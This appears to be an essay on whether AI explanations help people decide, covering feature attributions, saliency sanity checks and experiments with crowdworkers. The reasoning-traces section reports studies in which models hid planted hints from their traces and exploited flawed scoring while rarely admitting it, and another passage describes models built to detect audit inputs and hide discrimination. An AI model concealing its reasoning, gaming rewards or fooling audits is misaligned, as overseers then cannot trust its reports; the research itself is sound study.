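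The usefulness of advice thus depends on what the person already knows as well as on the AI's accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about new models. Progress on benchmarks increases the value of an AI's output on its own, but its value to someone using the AI as an adviser depends on how it combines with their own information.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

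Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze, where the question is whether any path leads to the exit. If an AI just answers "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, they can trace it in seconds and see whether it goes through a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution can take an extremely long time but checking one is quick.

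An AI that is usually wrong can still help if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers and an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always show whether its answer is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the AI's correct answers and solve the rest themselves, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. The second term is smaller than in the formula for two possible answers, where rejecting the wrong answer gives the right one.

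Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which often does little to help people check it. For instance, a film review may praise the special effects but end in disappointment. If an AI calls the review positive and highlights the praise, the highlights may be faithful, meaning they show what the AI relied on, but the answer is still wrong. People may also reject a correct answer because its explanation is bad. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important than verifiability, because even an unfaithful explanation can help someone check the answer.

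Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In three others, the combination also did better than either alone, but it did so without explanations too. In the remaining 21, it did not. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks when the results were already known. Four of the five successes involved answering questions and the fifth involved a maze, so none was much like identifying an aircraft.

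Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything, because it may be statistically related to the AI's errors. Suppose a saliency map highlights empty sky instead of the aircraft for 60% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. Among the 100 alerts, the operator would see this with 12 of the 20 wrong labels and 8 of the 80 right ones. Rejecting every label with such a map would raise correct decisions from 80 to 84, though no single map would prove its label wrong.

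Such a clue has to be strong, however. If the highlighted sky appeared with 40% of wrong labels and 15% of right ones, the operator would reject 8 wrong labels and 12 right ones, and correct decisions would fall to 76. If both errors are equally serious, the more accurate the system is, the stronger a clue must be to justify rejecting a label. When 80% of labels are right, the clue must be more than four times as common with wrong labels as with right ones, and when 95% are right, more than 19 times as common.

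Fok and Weld allow for some of this. They describe verification as a spectrum, and mention that it is a warning sign when an AI for lung scans highlights something outside the lung. But their claim is too strong if it means an explanation must let people check the answer itself.

### The cost of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may decide not to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. In their account, a person follows the AI, does the task alone or checks the AI's answer, depending on which seems most worth the time and effort.

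The idea is easy to put into numbers. If a share 1 − *a* of recommendations is wrong, a mistake costs *L* and checking would catch every mistake, then checking is worth up to:

$$(1-a)\,L$$

Suppose a clerk reviews benefit claims with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and each mistake takes 30 minutes to correct later. Checking a claim saves up to 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average. If a check takes 10 minutes, the clerk will follow the AI without checking. An explanation that points to the relevant document and cuts the check to 2 minutes makes checking worthwhile. If a check already took only 3 minutes, the clerk would have checked anyway, and the explanation would save a minute without preventing any more mistakes.

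The model therefore predicts that explanations reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to understand, and that people check more when they have more to lose from a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for these predictions in maze experiments. They suggest that many earlier studies found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

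Checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the clerk's AI reaches 98% accuracy, a check prevents an average of only 36 seconds of lost time, so even the 2-minute check is no longer worthwhile. The clerk then misses the few mistakes that remain. This is reasonable if the only harm from a mistake is 30 minutes of the clerk's time, but not if a family also loses its income.

Task difficulty can increase or reduce overreliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) summarizes earlier research that links harder tasks and more elaborate explanations to more overreliance. The two findings are compatible, since people are tempted to follow the AI on hard tasks, and a long explanation gives them more to check.

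### Decisions that nobody can check in time

A person can check a route through the maze by looking at the maze, but many high-stakes decisions can't be checked using the information available at the time. A fraud investigator may be in a fairly similar position to the person with the maze, because an explanation that points to two identical invoices lets them compare the invoices in a minute. Checking is harder for a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The biopsy would show whether the disease is present, but the doctor has to decide before seeing the result and may never find out if they decide against it. A judge considering whether a defendant will reoffend has to predict something that has not happened yet.

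In cases like the judge's, following a wrong recommendation is not always an error of judgement. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical files. The AI gives the same advice for both, but one repays and the other defaults. Judged by the outcome, a loan officer who follows the advice both times has relied on the AI correctly once and wrongly once, although nothing in the files could have distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the human or the AI.

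The result about ideal reasoners limits what explanations can do here. If 100 aircraft produce identical tracks and 80 are hostile, no explanation calculated from those tracks can separate the 80 from the 20. An explanation might keep an operator from getting fewer than 80 decisions right, but getting more than 80 right requires new evidence, such as a flight plan or a pilot's view of the aircraft.

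Under the cost-benefit model, high stakes should encourage checking, but an operator with four minutes can't complete a check that takes ten. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to high-stakes or uncertain decisions. They cite a 2021 study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

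An explanation can still help the radar operator decide how to use the four minutes. If it shows that the missing transponder reply contributed most to the score, the operator can call air traffic control and ask about an airliner with a broken transponder. If the controllers know of one, the explanation has helped prevent a disaster, even though it did not show whether the aircraft was hostile. If nobody answers, the operator must decide on the same evidence as before.

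## Tests of whether explanations describe the model

The operator calls air traffic control about a broken transponder because the explanation listed the missing reply as the main reason for the score. If the classifier had reacted to the heading instead, the call would waste part of the four minutes. An explanation can guide a check like this only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what the model reacted to. Researchers can test faithfulness without operators by altering the model or its inputs and seeing whether the explanation changes as it should.

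### How Shapley attribution divides a score

The best-known feature attributions are SHAP values. They are based on a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and its output as the payout.

Suppose a simplified threat score runs from 0 to 100 and has two inputs: an aircraft's speed and whether it answers the radio query. The score is 10 for a slow aircraft that answers, 30 for a fast one that answers, 20 for a slow one that doesn't, and 80 for a fast one that doesn't. To explain the 80, one starts from 10 and adds the high speed and the failure to answer in both possible orders.

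| Order | High speed adds | No transponder reply adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Transponder first | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 40 | 30 |

Speed receives 40 and the transponder 30, which together with the starting 10 make 80. For a model with *d* inputs, the share of input *j* is:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{J} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\big]$$

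Here *J* runs over every group of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *v(J)* is the average score when only the inputs in *J* have their actual values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

The shares add up correctly, but they don't show how much of the score depends on the two features appearing together. Speed alone adds 20 points to the baseline of 10 and silence alone adds 10, so without an interaction an aircraft with both would score 40. The other 40 points appear only when both features are present, and the method gives half of them to each. A second model that scored 10 with neither feature, 50 with speed alone, 40 with silence alone and 80 with both would have no interaction, yet its shares would also be 40 and 30. If the transponder began to answer, the first model's score would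 drop to 30 and the second's to 50. With an alarm threshold of 40, only the first model would cancel the alert, and an operator who had seen only the attribution could not know which outcome to expect.

The shares also don't show whether 80 is right. If analysts had mislabelled half the training tracks, the attribution would look just as tidy.

Another weakness is in how *v(J)* is calculated. A real classifier needs a value for every input, so the software fills in the missing ones from other tracks. This can produce aircraft that could never exist, such as one with a jet's speed and a hovering helicopter's height. In 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated by race on real cases but detected artificial ones and didn't discriminate on them. As a result, SHAP and a similar method called LIME often gave harmless reasons for the models' decisions.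 A manufacturer could in principle use the same trick to pass an audit.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard test for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing learned was left. A saliency map that describes what a network learned should change a great deal when those weights are replaced. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

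Two methods passed both tests: the plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that produces much cleaner pictures, failed, as did a combination of it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers destroyed. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

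Some results depended on how the researchers looked at the maps. With a popular method called Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions was unrelated to the original. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a real explanation.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a map of random dots would easily pass the randomization test, because two sets of random dots never resemble each other. In a different test, they blurred the areas that each map marked as most important and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test, even though it had failed the randomization test and the plain gradient had passed.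 Binder and colleagues also argued that faithful maps should stay partly the same when only the later layers are random. For example, if the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank on the map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks also depend on the choice of task. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object in these images and passed the check. Passing therefore proves little about whether an explanation describes the model, and although failing is a serious warning, it may still depend on the task.

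Work from 2026 mostly accepts this more modest reading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation as one diagnostic among others. The original problem remains, though. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the test on newer networks and found that some maps kept much of their structure after full randomisation. On a vision transformer, maps from before and after randomisation had a correlation as high as 0.45, even though the underlying calculation had changed about as much as possible.

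The same work compared how well maps fit the object in the picture with how well they identify the pixels the network used. Its new method put 71% of the highlighting inside the object, against 64% for the best older method. But removing the highlighted pixels lowered the network's score less than it did with some older methods, which suggests that the neater map was less faithful. An operator therefore has little reason to trust a map more because it neatly covers the aircraft.

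### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. If methods usually agreed, users might worry less about the flaws of each.

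The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, covering criminal risk scores, credit, news articles and photographs. Their measures included how many of the most important features two methods shared and how many they ranked in the same position. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which large patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

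Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose. They chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, although nobody had shown that it was right more often.

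Some of these disagreements are harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a threat score rises steeply with speed up to 350 knots and is flat above that. For an aircraft at 400 knots, the gradient for speed is zero, because one knot more or less doesn't change the score. SHAP may still assign speed a large value, because the score is much higher than it would be for an average aircraft. Both results are correct, but an operator who saw only the word "importance" would not know what the number measured.

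Other disagreements come from chance. LIME explains a case by making many copies with slight random changes, running the model on them and fitting a straight-line formula to the results. A new set of copies therefore gives a somewhat different explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

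*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may remove a source of confusion, but agreement alone is weak evidence that explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can agree because both miss the same thing.

Explanations can also change when engineers retrain the model. Suppose aircraft far from the civil corridor are nearly always the ones heading for the battery. A network can learn to rely on either fact and be equally accurate, and which one it uses may depend on the random numbers at the start of training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs overlap like this, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When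 two inputs were interchangeable, retraining reversed their order up to half the time.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values and report a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. This cut reversals to below 1%. The method suits a scientist who wants to know which facts carry information about hostile aircraft, but it is less useful to the operator, because the battery runs only one network. If that network relies almost entirely on the heading, a reported tie between heading and distance from the corridor is stable but misdescribes the network.

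### What an attribution reveals about a model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a family of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't be relied on to show how changing an input would change a model's score. Even if speed has a large positive share in an aircraft's threat score, flying faster might not raise that score.

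The methods in this family are complete, meaning that the inputs' shares add up to the difference between this score and a baseline, such as the average score. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. Completeness causes much of the trouble, although both properties sound desirable.

Two models that score an aircraft only on its speed could both give 10 at the baseline of 200 knots and 50 at 400 knots. Completeness then requires speed's share of the score at 400 knots to be 40 in both. In the first model, the score rises steadily with speed and keeps rising beyond 400 knots. In the second, it peaks at 70 at 350 knots and is falling when it reaches 50 at 400. Speed therefore has the same share in both models, even though flying slightly faster than 400 knots would raise the score in the first and lower it in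 the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that one can construct such pairs for any local behaviour a user might ask about, as long as the type of model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide whether the score is rising or falling. Let sensitivity be the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity its worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. Then:

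$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Guessing by coin toss is enough to score 1. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are usually wrong. The models that cause the problem might never arise in practice. To test whether the problem does arise, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output depended on that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none did on images.

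Their alternative was to run the model many times with different inputs and look at the results. For ten pixels, they calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the output cannot jump too sharply. This is much easier for a classifier with five inputs. A program could try the radar track at fifty different speeds in well under a second and show the operator how the score changes. The display would accurately describe the model's behavior at those speeds, which the share of 40 does not.

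Later work has extended the theorem and shown its limits. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) found that some reasonable-sounding requirements contradict each other. For instance, the shares cannot always add up to the score itself, with no baseline, if any input that the model ignores must receive zero. A model that always outputs 50 ignores every input, so its shares would all be zero but would also have to add up to 50.

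In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as informative if it helps a reader who already knows the score narrow down further how the model might behave on other cases. They proved that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size, and that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general. The same explanations become informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow, or that the score can change only slowly.

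A developer who can guarantee that a small change in speed never moves the score by more than a few points partly fixes this problem and makes every explanation of that model more useful. Without such a guarantee, an operator can't use the explanation of one track to conclude anything certain about the next.

### Reasoning traces and planted hints

Language models raise a different problem because their reasoning traces already look like explanations. Researchers usually test these traces by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

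In 2025 Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. One of the more troubling hints was a message suggesting that the model had obtained the answer without authorisation. Claude mentioned that hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Unfaithful traces were on average longer than faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Many of the unfaithful traces contained a detailed argument for the hinted answer but no reference to its source.

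Anthropic also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

A trace that omits a hint may still be accurate in other respects. A model can copy an answer from a hint without any intermediate steps, so it has no need to write anything down. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the test with hints that took some working out, and the traces nearly always showed the model using them. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a larger set of tests in which a second model read the traces to detect particular behaviours. It did much better with the traces than with actions and answers alone, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

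Traces therefore seem most dependable when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps. This does little to reassure the radar operator, because a model could label a track in one step and then write a plausible paragraph about it. The percentages also come from early 2025 models, which newer ones have replaced, so they may not hold for systems in use now. A buyer would need to repeat the test on the actual model, for example by adding a note that an officer thinks the aircraft is hostile and, if the label changes, checking whether the trace mentions the note.

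Some researchers bypass the trace and look at the model's internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of components, which a language model then labels with phrases such as "names of cities". Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the scrambling test to these labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomised the weights of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that labels for the randomised models often scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Many components of the random models responded to just one word, so a label could be accurate without describing anything the model had learned.

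Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders built on trained and random versions of one model. Those built on the trained version did significantly better on most tests that checked their components against known properties of the text. As with saliency maps, the result depends heavily on which test researchers choose.

### Replacing the black box

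In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Her main reason was that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model in every case would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the person relying on it does not know which cases those are.

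Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include the same idea in their definitions in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They say a separate explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and they would rather have experts verify a system's outputs than rely on explanations of them.

This is too strict if it covers every kind of explanation, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. The statement "with a transponder reply, the score would have been 0.41" leaves out nearly everything about the classifier, but it is true, and anyone with access to the classifier can confirm it by rerunning the track with a reply added. Rudin's argument is much stronger against attributions and simplified copies, which are presented as summaries of the whole calculation and are harder for users to check.

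Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A computer-generated list of three rules, based only on age, sex and number of past offences, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. The first rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and Rudin argued that at least one is then likely to be simple. A readable model also lets engineers notice mistakes in the data, which can make the next version more accurate.

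Krishna and colleagues express the more common view that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy than simple ones. This view and Rudin's can both be true, because which model is more accurate depends on the data. Rudin's claim concerns tables in which each column already means something, such as age or speed, and re-arrest is so hard to predict that a complex model has little room to do better. The claim has to be tested for each use. If a network labels 950 of 1,000 tracks correctly and a points score labels 930 correctly, the points score is the better choice only if operators, because they can read it, correct at least 20 more errors than they could with the network. If the two are equally accurate, there is little reason to choose the network.

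Images and language are the hardest cases for Rudin's position. A small photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, contains about 50,000 pixels, and none of them means anything on its own. The same brown pixel could belong to a tank or a barn. A short list of rules about pixels would be very inaccurate, and rules about wheels or gun barrels would require detecting those parts first, which in practice takes a neural network. Words present the same problem because their meaning depends on the rest of the sentence.

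Rudin and colleagues have tried to avoid this problem with networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, then add up the similarities to choose a label. These networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones at classifying photographs of birds. A person can follow the sum, but not how the network calculates each similarity. In 2021 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network could treat two patches as alike when a person would see no resemblance. The approach therefore moves the opacity to an earlier step, the similarity calculation, where it may or may not matter less.

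Rudin's advice is hard to fault for the radar track, which has five meaningful numbers, unless tests show that the network is clearly more accurate. But nobody yet has an interpretable model that analyses a drone's camera footage or summarises intelligence reports as well as an opaque one does.

Even where a faithful explanation exists, it may not be useful. The points score from the earlier example counts the radar track as hostile even if the aircraft is an airliner with a dead transponder, and every point is correct under the rules. An operator can follow the whole calculation, find nothing wrong with it and fire on the airliner. To avoid that, they would have to notice that something outside the calculation matters, such as the storm, and reading the calculation may not help them notice it. In one experiment that Krishna and colleagues cite, a supposedly interpretable model left people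 less able to spot its mistakes.

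## Experiments with the general public

Even a faithful explanation prevents mistakes only if people use it well. To test whether they do, researchers usually divide participants at random into three groups that make the same kind of decisions. One group works alone, another sees an AI's recommendation, and the third sees the recommendation with an explanation. Most participants are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online.

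### Why the bare recommendation is the comparison that matters

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues used this design with 300 crowdworkers in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). Half judged from a few facts whether a person had a high income, and the other half judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each participant made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Its explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough on their own to determine its prediction.

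On income, the group with explanations was clearly more accurate than the group working alone. The group given recommendations without explanations also beat the group working alone, and the gap between the two AI groups could be chance, since a gap that large would appear about 28% of the time even if explanations had no effect. On reoffending, none of the three groups differed significantly. Comparing the group with explanations only to people working alone can't show whether explanations help. It measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the explanation, and most of that effect can come from the recommendation.

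The explanations did not measurably raise people's confidence either. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations.

The explanations may still have had an effect. Each group had only 50 people, and individual scores typically varied by about 10 percentage points, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 4 points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points, which would matter in a hospital.

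### Reviews and exam questions

A second problem arises when the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises. They can become more accurate just by following it more often, as probably happened with the random highlights in Lai and Tan's experiment. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help, and concluded that the AI would have done better alone in every one. In one, people detected fake reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%.

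They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, of whom about 100 per condition passed the screening. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer, and for the exam it was a short written argument.

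On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlights explaining the recommendation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations also made no significant difference on the other two tasks. Having a person choose the highlights instead of a program did not help.

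The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they followed more of its recommendations in both cases. On the book reviews, however, accuracy was about 5% higher with explanations when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

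People's opinions of the AI did not match how accurate their answers were. The most popular version for beer reviews used highlights chosen by a person and showed the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. Of the people who saw this version, 70% called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure, but the first group's answers were not significantly more accurate.

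The comparison group in this experiment saw a confidence figure alongside the recommendation. The result shows that explanations added little to that figure, but they might still have improved on a recommendation shown alone.

### Apartment prices with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a model simple enough for people to read, whereas highlights and written arguments leave the model itself hidden. In four experiments, 3,800 crowdworkers estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's estimate. Others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and in some versions used six more inputs. The model's estimates were the same whether or not people saw the formula, so any difference between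 the groups came from seeing it.

People who saw the short formula understood the model in the sense that they became better at predicting its estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better to accept the model's estimate than to adjust it.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its estimate far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The published test statistics imply differences between the groups of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.35 in the second and fourth, which are conventionally considered small to moderate.

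There was no such gap in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the model. This suggested that the formula had distracted earlier participants from the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this idea in a fourth experiment by warning some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the warning corrected the model more, and those who saw the formula did about as well as those who did not. The researchers concluded that the extra numbers had probably overloaded people. The formula was still useful to the researchers, who had used it to work out which apartments the model would get wrong.

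### Easy mazes, hard mazes and ambiguous biographies

The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people tried to find the exits of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

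On small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), people followed wrong answers about equally often with and without the path. On large mazes (50 by 50), the path clearly reduced overreliance, and overall accuracy also rose. The cost-benefit account predicts this pattern.

Another experiment used the same mazes but changed the explanation. When the AI gave its path in words, such as "left, left, up, right", people over-relied on it more than with the highlighted path and about as much as with no explanation. Since the words and the highlighted path contained the same information, the difference must have come from how hard each was to use. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody followed a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version and each faced about three wrong answers. The last experiment measured how much money the explanations were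 worth to 76 people, who valued them more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

A study from Munich seems to show the opposite. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five, which included both physician and surgeon. An AI suggested an answer, and for about half of the participants it also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against it. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with explanations agreed with the AI's wrong answers slightly more often than people without.

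The two studies mean different things by "hard". A large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone who does the work will find one definite answer. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but the text fits more than one profession. Zhang and colleagues, who draw this distinction themselves, measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *m* is the share of people who chose the most popular of the five answers, then:

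$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \frac{m - 0.2}{0.8}$$

A biography on which 84% of people agree has a difficulty of 0.2, and one on which 52% agree has a difficulty of 0.6.

Verification cost can explain much of the apparent clash, provided one allows for checks that fail. The earlier formula valued a check at (1 − *a*)*L*, the share of wrong recommendations times the cost of a mistake, on the assumption that it would catch every mistake. If it catches only a share *c* of them, it is worth:

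$$(1-a)\,c\,L$$

Suppose that 20% of recommendations are wrong and that a mistake counts the same as 300 seconds of work. The other figures in the table are also invented, but they follow the structure of the two studies.

| Decision | Mistakes a check would catch | What a check is worth | Time to check without explanation | Time to check with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 100% | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
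| Large maze | 100% | 60 seconds | 180 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Clear biography | 90% | 54 seconds | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Ambiguous biography | 10% | 6 seconds | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |

This account predicts that people will check the small maze and the clear biography with or without an explanation, check the large maze only with one, and not check the ambiguous biography at all, because rereading it would rarely reveal the mistake. These predictions match three of the four findings. The exception is that explanations helped on clear biographies, which Zhang and colleagues had not expected either. Perhaps people were skimming, and a highlighted word that plainly did not fit the suggested profession made them stop.

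The Munich result could also be partly chance. It rests on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, most of middling difficulty, and the test for a changing effect only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.039). When the researchers used people's answers without any AI as the baseline, the two groups did not differ significantly at any level of difficulty. The maze results are firmer, but they come from a simulated AI whose mistakes anyone could see by looking for a wall. The operator of a classifier that reads radar tracks or scans has no such simple check, and so is often closer to the position of someone judging an ambiguous biography.

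### What the pooled evidence adds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Pooling experiments can detect effects that a single one would miss. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggested putting less effort into studying them.

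The analysis does not fully support that conclusion. It compares experiments that included explanations with experiments that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It also groups the highlighted maze path with highlighted words in a review. The average effect could therefore be near zero because some explanations help and others harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few experiments to test this.

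The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same screen design and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. A plausible reason is that people who know a subject well are also better at noticing when the advice is wrong.

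Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The newest synthesis on generative AI, mainly language models, is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026). It used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same as before. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35.

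This time, the gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). The comparison is again with people who had no AI at all, so the result doesn't show that language models have made explanations useful. If the stronger models in these experiments also gave explanations more often, their strength alone could account for the larger gain. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and treat the finding as a lead for future experiments. In the same analysis, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so the experiments in this section may understate what other people gain from it.

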